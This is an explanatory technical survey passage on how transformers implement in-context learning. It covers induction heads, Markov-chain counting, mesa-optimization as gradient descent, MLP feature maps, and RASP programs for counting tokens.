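| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Copy added by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C |

At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the copies in the bottom row. Only position 2 matches. The head copies the token at that position, so the network predicts B.

In regression terms, the first A is an input, B is its label and the last A is the query. The circuit pairs them in the opposite direction from Proposition 3, because a language model blocks attention to later positions. The input can't collect its label, so the label has to collect its input. Either way, both end up in one token. (Some heads in language models match on a shared class instead of an identical token.)

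*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that these heads account for most in-context learning in language models. The causal evidence comes from small models, where removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is correlational. Across models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, induction heads appeared at the same stage of training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Another mechanism that developed at the same time could have caused some of that improvement.

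### Counting what followed

An induction head often finds several matches. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies what networks do with them, using sequences from *Markov chains*, where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence had newly drawn probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context.

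The construction is the induction circuit, modified so that it averages over all matches. In A B A B A C A, A has been followed twice by B and once by C, so the circuit assigns probability 2/3 to B and 1/3 to C.

These raw frequencies are not quite the best answer. If there are $k$ possible tokens and all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

$$\frac{c + 1}{N + k},$$

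where $N$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current token and $c$ is how often the candidate followed. With three possible tokens, this gives 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. The two estimates converge as the context grows.

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only networks on chains with two or three states. The networks came close to the best possible loss, while a one-layer network did not. On an example input, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, as in the construction.

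The networks learned this circuit in stages. They first gave all tokens equal probability, then used how often each token had appeared in the context, and only after a long plateau began to count which tokens followed which. To find out whether the middle stage helped, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that overall frequencies were useless. The networks then learned the circuit much faster, even when tested on the original data, so the simpler solution based on frequencies seems to delay the better one.

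That experiment is causal evidence about training, but the evidence about the heads' roles is weaker because it comes from attention patterns and comparisons of outputs, not from removing heads. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that the study assumes unlimited training data and doesn't test whether the networks work on a different distribution of chains.

### Why training finds the right position

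Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study a family of tasks that includes Markov chains and prompts made of input-label pairs. Each token depends on at most one earlier position, called its parent. In a Markov chain, each token's parent is the previous token. In a prompt of pairs, each label's parent is its input, and the inputs have no parents.

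In the construction, the first layer's key-query product is a large multiple of a table with a 1 wherever position $j$ is the parent of position $i$. Each token therefore attends to its parent and copies it. The second layer's key-query product is a large multiple of the identity on tokens, so the last token attends to every position whose parent has the same value as it. The output is the average of the tokens at those positions.

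Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer networks on several such tasks and inspected the weights. To make the weights readable, they used an equivalent architecture that stores each layer's output in a new part of the residual stream instead of adding it to the old contents. Nearly all the entries stayed small, except those in the first layer's table of parents, the second layer's token comparison and the block that reads out the answer. They had not fixed this layout in advance, so it is strong evidence that training can produce both roles.

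Their main theorem explains how the first layer learns to find the parent. It covers a simplified network in which training changes only the two key-query blocks, the first before the second. The first block starts at zero. The second starts at a small multiple of the identity, so the network compares tokens from the beginning. The theorem shows that gradient descent learns which position to copy.

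The gradient pushes attention towards positions that are informative about the current token. The strength of the push towards the token's parent equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information, a standard measure of statistical dependence. Other positions get a weaker push because they are related to the current token only indirectly, if at all. In a prompt of input-label pairs, once the function is fixed, a label is independent of every token except its own input, so only that input gets any push.

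For a Markov chain with two states, the formula becomes simple. Let $\lambda$ be the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus one. It is positive for chains that tend to repeat and negative for chains that tend to alternate. The push towards the token $k$ positions back is then proportional to the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$ over chains. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, the averages are

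| Distance back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $\lambda^{k+1}$ | 1/6 | 0 | 1/15 | 0 | 1/28 |

The push is strongest towards the previous token, but there is also some towards the tokens three and five positions back. There is none towards those two or four back, because repeating and alternating chains cancel out. This explains why, midway through training, the first layer of Edelman and colleagues' networks attended more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. They also trace the pattern to averages of powers of $\lambda$ in their analysis of a simplified model.

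If each token depends on several earlier tokens, called its parents, the construction needs one first-layer head per parent. Nichani and colleagues found that different trained heads did attend to different parents, but they have not proved that training must produce this arrangement. Edelman and colleagues found something similar when each token depended on the previous two. Networks with three heads per layer approached the best loss, while networks with one head per layer could do no better than predict from a single previous token.

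All these circuits copy from a fixed position, which is a serious limit for text, where related words can be any distance apart. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) considers sequences in which the relevant distance differs between sequences. It gives a three-layer construction that uses the context to infer the distance before copying, and reports that trained Transformers learn this mechanism.

### Pairing learned from next-token prediction

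In the regression experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the loss depended only on the answer to the final query. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to predict every token, as language models do. The tokens were vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest systems, each sequence has its own matrix, which determines how each vector leads to the next. Each vector is therefore the label for the one before it and the input for the one after.

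Their construction assumes that each token already contains the current vector, the previous vector and an initial prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$, where $\Phi_0$ is the starting model. One linear head then adds

$$\eta\sum_{i \le t} (s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1})\,(s_{i-1}\cdot s_t)$$

to that prediction. The head compares the current vector with earlier *previous* vectors, just as an induction head does, and carries the error on what followed. This is one gradient step.

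Seven-layer softmax networks that received only one vector per token learned to build these pairs themselves. A linear probe on the first attention layer's output at position 50 recovered vector 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older vectors. First-layer attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, concentrated on the current and previous positions. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, the probe recovered vectors 46 to 49. This fits the theory, because a linear predictor for such a system needs more than one previous vector to predict the next.

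The evidence about later layers depends on the type of network. When the researchers gave a single linear layer inputs already paired with their labels, its trained weights matched the hand-built construction almost exactly. For six linear layers, they found a description that uses 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200. It reproduced the network well, but they could not translate it into their multi-layer construction.

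That construction is more complicated than a stack of gradient steps. Because each position can only use earlier tokens, stacking the one-step layer gives a biased algorithm that should be slower than ordinary gradient descent. The proposed alternative uses several layers to precondition the inputs, then takes one gradient step. In both linear and softmax networks, probes for the preconditioned inputs and for the next token became more accurate with depth. The networks' error curves also matched those of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to perform well, not to imitate the networks. These results are consistent with the algorithm, but they don't show that the networks use the preconditioned inputs to predict the next token.

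In one experiment, the researchers changed the network by replacing a softmax attention layer with a linear one trained to reproduce its outputs. If the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely affected the loss. The first layer could not be replaced this way. This is the result one would expect if the first layer pairs tokens and the later ones perform something close to linear regression, because copying one neighbour needs sharply focused attention.

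The researchers tested the trained networks on ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and labels alternate. A network that pairs every token with the next one will also pair each label with the following, unrelated input. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, it would add the false pair $(2, 3)$, and least squares on all three pairs would give a slope of 1.86 instead of 2. The networks performed worse on these prompts than regression on the true pairs alone. Their error rose briefly over the first few examples before it fell, and least squares on the overlapping pairs showed the same rise. This shared rise is hard to explain unless the networks form the false pairs.

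These experiments don't show when training must arrive at such a solution. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) give conditions on the data under which it does. They also prove that the resulting network recovers the true distribution only if the data meet a stronger condition on their moments (averages of powers and products).

### Matching without anything to memorise

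*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from random vectors. The query is a noisy, transformed copy of one vector in the context, and the target is a transformed copy of the vector after it. Both vectors are new in every prompt, so a model cannot answer by recalling associations from training. The matching vector has the same distribution as the others, so a model can identify it only by its correlation with the query.

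Gonon and colleagues scored heads by how closely their attention matched the previous-token and induction roles. Both scores stayed near chance during an initial plateau, then rose almost to 1 just as the loss dropped. The previous-token head always appeared in an earlier layer than the induction head. This held for every Transformer that solved the task, with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Other types of sequence model, including state-space models, did much worse with similar resources.

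The scores measure where heads attend, so they show only that the circuit and the ability appear together. A transfer experiment adds somewhat better evidence. The researchers froze a trained network's internal layers and retrained only its input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network quickly learned the new task, so what the frozen layers had learned was not specific to Gaussian vectors. But the experiment tests all the frozen layers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the two heads.

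The benchmark also favours very sharp attention. Gonon and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention model, the weights grow without limit if gradient descent brings the training loss to zero and some further technical conditions hold. As they grow, softmax puts nearly all the attention on the single best match.

### Induction heads as a case of gradient descent

In the abstract of their paper on linear regression, von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head could be understood as a specific case of in-context learning by gradient descent. Both mechanisms need the pairing layer, which supports this idea. It is harder to tell whether the head in the next layer also does the same thing in both.

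With a linear head and a small vocabulary, each token can be represented by a *one-hot* vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that token and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If each token's label is the token that follows it, one gradient step from zero therefore gives every token a score of $\eta/N$ times the number of times it has followed the current token. Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, which has no softmax, computes exactly these counts.

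Softmax breaks the equality because it divides by the number of matches. In the sequence A B A B A C D E, A is followed by B twice and by C once, while D is followed by E once. A gradient step with $\eta/N = 1/3$ gives the right frequencies after A, but after D it gives E only 1/3, whereas an induction head gives E a probability of 1. No single learning rate works for both tokens, because A occurs three times as often as D. The induction head's answer is the full least-squares solution, which plain gradient descent would take many steps to approach. One preconditioned step could also reach it, but the preconditioner would have to depend on the counts in the prompt.

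With continuous vectors, the two mechanisms differ much more. Von Oswald and colleagues call them "two opposite extremes" in the mesa-optimization paper. A gradient step uses every example in proportion to its dot product with the query, while an induction head with sharp attention returns what followed the closest match. The size of the key-query product determines where a softmax head falls between these extremes. It was small in the regression layers that He and colleagues trained, which kept the heads nearly linear.

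Which extreme works better depends on the task. For linear dynamics, least squares stays accurate as the number of dimensions grows, provided the context grows in proportion. Copying from the closest match gets much worse, because even the closest of many random vectors is usually far away. For match-and-copy, sharp attention works better because it removes nearly all the noise that unwanted successors add to a gradient step. In 16 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.25 in magnitude. If the query exactly equals one vector in a context with 1,000 other pairs, a gradient step adds the right successor with weight 1, but the unwanted successors add up to a vector about eight times as long.

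So the claim is right about the pairing layer and exact for counting with linear attention, but it does not extend to the sharp softmax matching that induction heads are named for. Reversing the sign of the query after the pairing layer would distinguish the two mechanisms in a trained network. A gradient step from zero would give a prediction with the opposite sign, while a sharp induction head would switch to a different example and copy its successor.

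## MLP layers as arithmetic units and as feature maps

The constructions described so far use attention heads for nearly everything, but the MLP can also take part in regression. In some constructions, it does the multiplications and additions of the learning algorithm. In others, it computes features of each input, and attention then does the regression on those features. Experiments on trained networks have so far supported the feature maps better than the arithmetic.

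### A gradient step in nine operations

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, build a gradient step for softmax Transformers out of four primitive operations, each of which takes one layer:

- *mov* copies numbers from one token to a later one.
- *mul* multiplies two vectors or matrices stored in the same token.
- *div* divides stored numbers by the absolute value of another stored number.
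- *aff* applies a fixed linear transformation to stored numbers and can add a constant.

Inputs and labels occupy separate tokens, and every token has empty slots for intermediate results. The step updates the regression weights $w$ using a single example $(x, y)$:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\bigl(x\,(w\cdot x - y) + \lambda w\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Take the example $(2, 4)$ and the query 3, with a starting weight of 1.5, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The right answer under $y = 2x$ is 6.

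| Layer | Operation | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mov | copies $x$ into the label's token | 2 |
| 2 | aff | computes $w\cdot x$ | 3 |
| 3 | aff | subtracts $y$ | −1 |
| 4 | mul | multiplies the error by $x$ | −2 |
| 5 | aff | writes $w$ into an empty slot | 1.5 |
| 6 | aff | adds $\lambda w$ to the result of layer 4 | −2 |
| 7 | aff | subtracts $2\alpha$ times that from $w$ | 1.9 |
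| 8 | mov | copies the new weight into the query's token | 1.9 |
| 9 | mul | multiplies it by the query | 5.7 |

(The published chain subtracts $\lambda w$ in layer 6, which has the wrong sign.)

Attention moves information between tokens only in layers 1 and 8. The MLPs do all the arithmetic, most of which is linear. For the linear operations, the construction adds a large constant before the GeLU nonlinearity (a smooth approximation of ReLU) and subtracts it afterwards, because GeLU is almost a straight line for large positive inputs.

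Layers 4 and 9 are harder because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the prompt. The construction uses the curvature of GeLU near zero:

$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\bigr).$$

For 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.0195 instead of 0.02, an error of about 3 per cent. Making the inputs ten times smaller reduces the relative error about a hundredfold, so the MLP can improve its accuracy by dividing the inputs by a large number $N$ and multiplying the result by $N^2$. Multiplying by $N^2$ also magnifies rounding errors, which may be one reason why Liu and colleagues found that Transformers struggle to learn precise multiplication. ReLU has no curvature, so an MLP that uses it can only approximate the product with straight segments.

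A linear attention head takes a gradient step in one layer because its output already multiplies a query, a key and a value together. Akyürek and colleagues do not use this product. Their keys and queries contain only positions, so each head attends to the same places whatever numbers the prompt contains. In the one-layer construction, the attention scores are dot products of inputs, so they change with the numbers. Changing the numbers in a prompt and checking whether the attention patterns change would therefore help show which construction a trained network is closer to.

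### Why the layout is a poor guide to trained networks

The nine layers process one example. A further example needs about six more layers, because the network must compute a new error from the updated weights. A 16-layer network could therefore process only two examples, but Akyürek and colleagues trained 16-layer networks that closely matched least squares on prompts of up to 40 examples.

They also give a construction for ridge regression, which adds one example at a time to a stored matrix inverse. It uses 14 operations per example, including a division done with layer normalisation. If one entry of a vector is much larger than the rest, normalising the vector amounts to dividing everything by that entry. With eight input dimensions, the construction needs more than 200 slots in each token, while trained networks came close to ridge regression with 16 slots.

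The proofs show only that a given number of layers and slots is enough, so these mismatches do not count against them. But the mismatches do make the construction a poor hypothesis about which layer does what. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether training finds weights that match the construction.

### Which textbook method the outputs match

In their first test on trained networks, Akyürek and colleagues compared outputs and did not use the construction. They trained Transformers to predict every label in prompts of 40 examples, mostly with eight input dimensions. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of a textbook method. They also fitted a linear model to the network's predictions on fresh queries and compared that model's weights with the textbook method's.

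On data without noise, a 16-layer network matched least squares far better than it matched nearest neighbours, a single gradient step or one pass of gradient descent through the examples. They then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and drew the true weights with variance $\tau^2$. The best possible predictor for such data is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. At each of five noise levels, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the optimal one:

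| $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in the data | Difference from least squares | Difference from ridge with penalty 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0048 |
| 1/4 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 4/9 | 0.0041 | 0.00006 |

(At 1/4, ridge with penalty 1/4 came closer than either, with a difference of 0.00003.)

This close agreement is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Training minimises the squared prediction error, so any network that trains well must approach the best possible predictor, however it computes its predictions.

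Smaller networks are more informative because they have to fall short of the optimum in some particular way. On noise-free data, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as distinct phases, with a different algorithm in each.

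A single iterative algorithm could produce the same sequence. Each gradient step of size $c$ multiplies the error by $1 - cs$ in a direction where the prompt's inputs have eigenvalue $s$, so $k$ steps from zero recover a fraction $1 - (1-cs)^k$ of the true weight there. Ridge regression recovers $s/(s+\lambda)$. Both recover the least in directions where the examples vary little, so a few gradient steps resemble ridge regression and many resemble least squares. The comparison included one gradient step and one pass through the examples, but not a longer run of gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether deeper networks switch to another method or take more steps of the same one.

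Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent all make predictions that are linear in the query. The largest trained networks' predictions were not entirely linear when the prompt contained fewer examples than input dimensions, although they became more linear as examples were added. So even where the networks' outputs are close to those of these algorithms, the networks aren't running any of them exactly.

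### Probes for the weight vector

In their other test, Akyürek and colleagues probed a trained 16-layer network on four-dimensional problems for two quantities, the moment vector $X^\top y = \sum_i y_i x_i$ and the least-squares weight vector.

Each probe took a learned weighted average of the activations at all positions in one layer and passed the result through a linear map or a small MLP. The researchers trained separate probes for each number of examples. The probes could recover the moment vector starting around layer 7 and the weight vector starting around layer 12. To recover either vector after $n$ examples, they relied mostly on the token of the $n$th label. Once four examples had determined the answer, the probes weighted all later label tokens equally.

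This agrees with the construction in two ways. The products of inputs and labels appear before the finished weights, and both appear in label tokens, where the construction computes them. But these are weak predictions. With causal attention, the $n$th label's token is the first position with access to all $n$ examples. Many algorithms also compute the two quantities in this order. The first estimate of gradient descent from zero is a multiple of the moment vector $X^\top y$, and it approaches the least-squares weights only after many steps. Any method that multiplies $X^\top y$ by an inverse matrix also computes the products before the weights.

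The MLP probes were more accurate than the linear ones, which suggests that the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly, whereas the construction stores them as plain numbers that a linear probe could read. But an MLP probe can also compute part of a quantity itself. After one example, the moment vector is $y_1 x_1$. If an early layer has copied the input into the label's token, a GeLU probe can multiply the input by the label the same way the construction does.

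As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another network on tasks where every entry of $w$ was always 1, then probed it on prompts with varying $w$. The probes did much worse, so their success on the original network was not automatic. But the control is weak, because a network trained with a fixed $w$ can answer from the query alone and discard the labels. A network that merely kept the labels would give the probes more information, even if it never computed a weight vector. A stricter control would train the same probes to predict other functions of the examples that no regression algorithm needs.

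Even a perfect probe would not show whether later layers use the information it finds. In the construction, layer 8 copies the new weights to the query, so replacing them with the weights from another prompt should change the answer to match. Akyürek and colleagues did not test this, and they call their probing evidence preliminary.

### Regression on features from an MLP

Suppose a prompt contains the examples $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which fit $y = x^2$. A linear attention head that takes a gradient step from zero adds up $y_i x_i$, gets $-1 + 1 = 0$ and predicts zero for every query. More linear attention layers don't help. Vladymyrov and colleagues' result implies that flipping the sign of the query flips the sign of the prediction, so no stack of these layers can predict the correct value, 4, for both 2 and $-2$.

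An MLP that replaces each input with its square solves the problem. Both examples become $(1, 1)$, and a gradient step with learning rate 1 gives a weight of 1. The prediction for the query 2 is then $1 \times 2^2 = 4$.

Von Oswald and colleagues state the general version as Proposition 2. An MLP with its residual connection turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$ and leaves the label alone. The linear attention layer that follows takes a gradient step on

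$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2.$$

Starting from $W = 0$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,k(x_i, x_{\text{query}}), \qquad k(x, z) = m(x)\cdot m(z).$$

The function $k$ is a *kernel*, a measure of similarity between two inputs. The formula is the same as for the one-layer construction, except that $k$ replaces the plain dot product.

To perform several gradient steps, a transformer must keep using the same features in later layers. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using an MLP only in the first layer and leave open what happens if later MLPs change the features again.

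In the squaring example, the MLP can use the GeLU trick, because $\mathrm{GeLU}(x) + \mathrm{GeLU}(-x)$ is approximately proportional to $x^2$ for small $x$. A hidden unit that helps to multiply two numbers therefore looks the same in both constructions, but the numbers being multiplied are different. An MLP used as an arithmetic unit works on errors and weights that depend on the examples in the prompt, whereas one used as a feature map applies a fixed function to each token, so changing one example doesn't change the features of the others. Researchers can check whether this holds in a trained network without knowing what the features are.

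### The sine-wave experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves. Each task had its own amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$, and its prompt contained ten points from the curve $y = a\sin(x + \rho)$. The task suits the construction well because

$$a\sin(x+\rho) = a\cos\rho\,\sin x + a\sin\rho\,\cos x.$$

Every curve is therefore linear in the same two features, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. An MLP that computes them reduces the task to regression with two unknown weights.

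The network mapped each token into 40 dimensions, applied an MLP with 160 hidden units and finished with one linear attention layer. In one version, the researchers trained all the weights. In the other, they fixed the attention weights to the gradient-step construction and trained only the embedding and the MLP. Both versions started from the same random embedding and MLP weights.

The two versions reached the same loss. They made similar predictions before the attention layer and produced similar final curves. The slopes of the curves with respect to the query also agreed closely.

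So training the attention weights brought no visible benefit over writing them by hand. This is weaker evidence for the construction than the match on linear regression, because the trained MLP can make up for differences in the attention layer. Suppose the trained key-query product were a symmetric preconditioner $A$ with positive eigenvalues instead of the identity. The scores would be $m(x_i)^\top A\,m(x_{\text{query}})$, and an MLP that outputs $A^{1/2}m(x)$ would give the same scores with an identity matrix. Matching losses therefore can't show that the trained attention weights equal the construction's, although the similar curves suggest that both versions found much the same solution.

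The experiment also departs from Proposition 2 in that the MLP received each example's label along with its input, while the query's label slot contained zero. Unlike a pure feature map, the MLP could therefore alter the labels and compute different features for an example and a query with the same input.

### Lower layers for features, upper layers for regression

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, designed a task whose true features are known, which makes the role easier to test. They chose a fixed function $\Phi$, itself a small neural network, and generated labels by

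$$y_i = w\cdot\Phi(x_i) + \text{noise}.$$

The weights $w$ change with every prompt, but $\Phi$ stays the same throughout training. The best strategy is to store $\Phi$ in the Transformer's weights and infer only $w$ from the prompt, using ridge regression on the features.

Their construction does this in two stages. If $\Phi$ has $L$ layers, the first $L + 2$ layers of the Transformer compute $\Phi(x_i)$ at each input token and copy it into the label token that follows. The remaining layers perform ridge regression by gradient descent and produce a prediction at every input token. The number of these layers grows in proportion to $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $\kappa$ increases with the size of the features relative to the ridge penalty. The construction uses a normalised ReLU instead of softmax.

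Small Transformers trained on this task came close to the best possible error. Guo and colleagues used linear probes and found that lower layers computed the representation and upper layers did the regression, often with a clear boundary between them. They also found copies of the inputs and of their representations in specific tokens, as the construction requires.

A linear probe for $\Phi(x_i)$ is more convincing than a nonlinear probe for least-squares weights, because $\Phi$ is nonlinear and a linear probe can't compute it from the raw input. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that causal methods would be even more convincing.

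Their *pasting* experiment partly addresses this. They removed the lower layers and fed ordinary linear regression prompts into the upper layers through a newly trained embedding. The upper layers performed nearly optimal linear regression. Because the embedding transforms each token separately, it can't compare examples, so the ability to learn from them must have come from the upper layers.

This is good evidence that the upper layers can do regression on suitable inputs. We can only infer that they do the same on the original prompts, though the probes make this plausible. The experiment also doesn't identify the algorithm, because it tests only accuracy, and gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method would all pass, though plain gradient descent would probably need more layers than a small Transformer has left after computing the features.

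Guo and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which different prompts could use different representations. Their probes suggested that the network did regression first and then chose among the representations, so the stages need not come in the order that the term "feature map" implies.

### More features than one layer can hold

A feature map works only if it is large enough to hold the features that the task needs. The number of features needed can grow quickly with the number of inputs. For example, a quadratic function of 20 inputs can use all 210 products of two inputs (counting squares).

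*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this limit. It shows that linear attention alone fails on quadratic functions, and that adding feed-forward layers (another name for MLPs) allows gradient steps on nonlinear features. The widths of the token vectors and the feed-forward layer restrict what a single block can learn, but deeper networks avoid this restriction by computing different parts of the kernel in different layers.

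For finding these roles in a trained network, the most important part of the result is that the work can be divided among the layers in many ways. One network might compute $x_1x_2$ in its first MLP and $x_3x_4$ in its third, while another does the reverse. The paper leaves open whether some order is best for learning. Until this is known, not finding a feature in the layer where a construction puts it is not evidence that the network lacks the feature.

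### Rewriting the context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the MLP's role in a third way. It shows that the context has the same effect on a query as a change to the MLP's weights would.

As an example with single numbers, suppose the attention layer outputs 2 for a query alone and 6 when the query follows some examples. If the MLP's first weight is 5, the examples raise the product of that weight and its input from 10 to 30. Removing the examples and changing the weight to 15 also gives 30, so the rest of the network produces the same output.

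With vectors, let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone and $A(C,x)$ the output with context $C$. Write $\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$ for the difference, and let $W$ now be the first weight matrix of the MLP. The equivalent change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W + \Delta W)A(x) = W A(C,x)$. $\Delta W$ has *rank one*, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. If the MLP has a residual connection, its final bias must also change by $\delta$. For a stack of layers, the calculation applies to each layer in turn.

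The identity is exact as long as $A(x)$ isn't zero, but it is much less specific than a construction. It holds for trained weights, random weights and weights that ignore the labels completely. Dherin and colleagues prove it for any layer that can take in a context, and they checked it on a recurrent network, which has no attention. Because the identity holds so generally, we can't use it to learn what training did to a particular network.

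They go further and write the changes as gradient descent. Let $W_i$ be the equivalent weights after the first $i$ context tokens. Then

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W),$$

where $h = 1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ and $\Delta_i = -(W_{i+1} - W_i)/h$. The "loss" $L_i$ is defined using the very change that it is supposed to explain. Since its gradient is $\Delta_i$, the equation just says that $W_{i+1}$ equals $W_i$ plus the difference between them. *Any* sequence of matrices can be written in this form, including one produced by rolling dice. The loss doesn't measure prediction error and, unless $\Delta_i$ is zero, has no minimum to descend to. Nostalgebraist's complaint about choosing the objective afterwards applies here in full.

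The experiments mostly confirm the algebra. Dherin and colleagues trained a one-layer softmax Transformer on linear regression with two input dimensions. Its output with the prompt matched its output with the changed weights to about seven decimal places. In a ten-layer network, the two outputs matched to about six.

They also found that the changes get smaller as the prompt gets longer, and compared this to gradient descent converging. A simpler explanation is that a softmax head outputs an average, and one more token shifts an average over $n$ tokens by roughly $1/n$, unless a few tokens receive most of the attention. In the recurrent network, the identity also held but the changes did not converge, so the shrinking seems to come from how attention combines tokens.

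In a comparison whose result was not guaranteed, Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned the MLP matrix by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples, one at a time. The test error fell in a similar way, and the fine-tuned change pointed in much the same direction as the equivalent change. This is evidence about that network, but it is limited because the measure of direction ignores the size of the change, and without other learning rules for comparison, we can't tell how much of the agreement is specific to gradient descent.

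The equivalent change also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one new matrix for all queries. It is not unique, because adding any matrix that sends $A(x)$ to zero works equally well. Dherin and colleagues point out both facts. They also connect the rank-one form to methods that edit facts in language models by making rank-one changes to MLP weights. But the form alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a rank-one change is always enough to correct a matrix's output for a single input.

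In the formula, everything that the network has learned from the examples enters $\Delta W$ through $\delta$, which the attention layer computes. To explain in-context learning in this block, we therefore have to say what $\delta$ is and why. This suggests that in-context learning has more to do with the internals of attention than with the ability of neural networks to turn changes in their input into changes in their weights, whereas Dherin and colleagues conclude that the reverse may be true.

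In the one-layer construction, if the attention layer comes before the MLP and the starting weights are zero, $\delta$ should be zero in the input slots and $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$ in the label slot. Almost every other setting of the attention weights would give a different $\delta$.

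## Counting tokens by attention or by MLP

In the regression constructions, attention and MLP layers can divide the computation in many ways. The *histogram task* is simple enough to show this division in full. For each token in a sequence, the network must output how often that token occurs, so A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. Some constructions compare the tokens with attention and others with the MLP, and trained networks show signs of both.

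### A programming language for heads and layers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. *Elementwise* operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations describe an attention head. `select` marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, such as holding the same token, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions. RASP has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

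Counting is awkward in this language because heads average. If a head attends equally to all copies of a token and each copy has the value 1, the average is 1 however many copies there are. The counting program gets round this with a marker at the start of the sequence, to which every position also attends. With the library function for counting written out, it is

```
matches = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==);
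share   = aggregate(matches, indicator(indices == 0));
hist    = 1/share - 1;
```

The marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, so the head outputs the marker's share of the attention. With $w$ matching tokens, this share is $1/(1+w)$, and the MLP converts it back to $w$. For the string A B A, the steps are:

| Current token | Attends to | Marker's share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
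| A | marker, A, A | 1/3 | 2 |
| B | marker, B | 1/2 | 1 |
| A | marker, A, A | 1/3 | 2 |

This takes one layer with one head. Without a marker, the program uses the first token instead and needs a second head to check whether that token is a match.

### Testing the predicted sizes

A RASP program gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, training four networks of the predicted size on each, with sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of the four networks reached over 99.5 per cent accuracy on seven of the tasks and 96 per cent on the eighth, listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency.

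They then trained smaller networks to see whether the predicted sizes were also necessary. These are some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Predicted layers; heads per layer | Predicted size | One head fewer per layer | One layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 2; 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 |
| Histogram without a marker | 1; 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – |
| Double histogram | 2; 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 |
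| Sort | 2; 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 |

In the double histogram task, the model must count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as that token. Removing a layer also removes its heads, so Weiss and colleagues tried one layer fewer with twice as many heads per layer. Accuracy on the double histogram rose to 83.5 per cent, so much of the drop in accuracy may have come from having too few heads. Accuracy on reversal reached only 41.2 per cent.

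Networks sorted almost as well without the extra layer. The RASP program compares every pair of tokens, which works for any alphabet, but the one-layer networks attended almost evenly to the whole sequence. Weiss and colleagues infer that these networks counted how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and computed the order from those counts. This method works only when the alphabet is limited.

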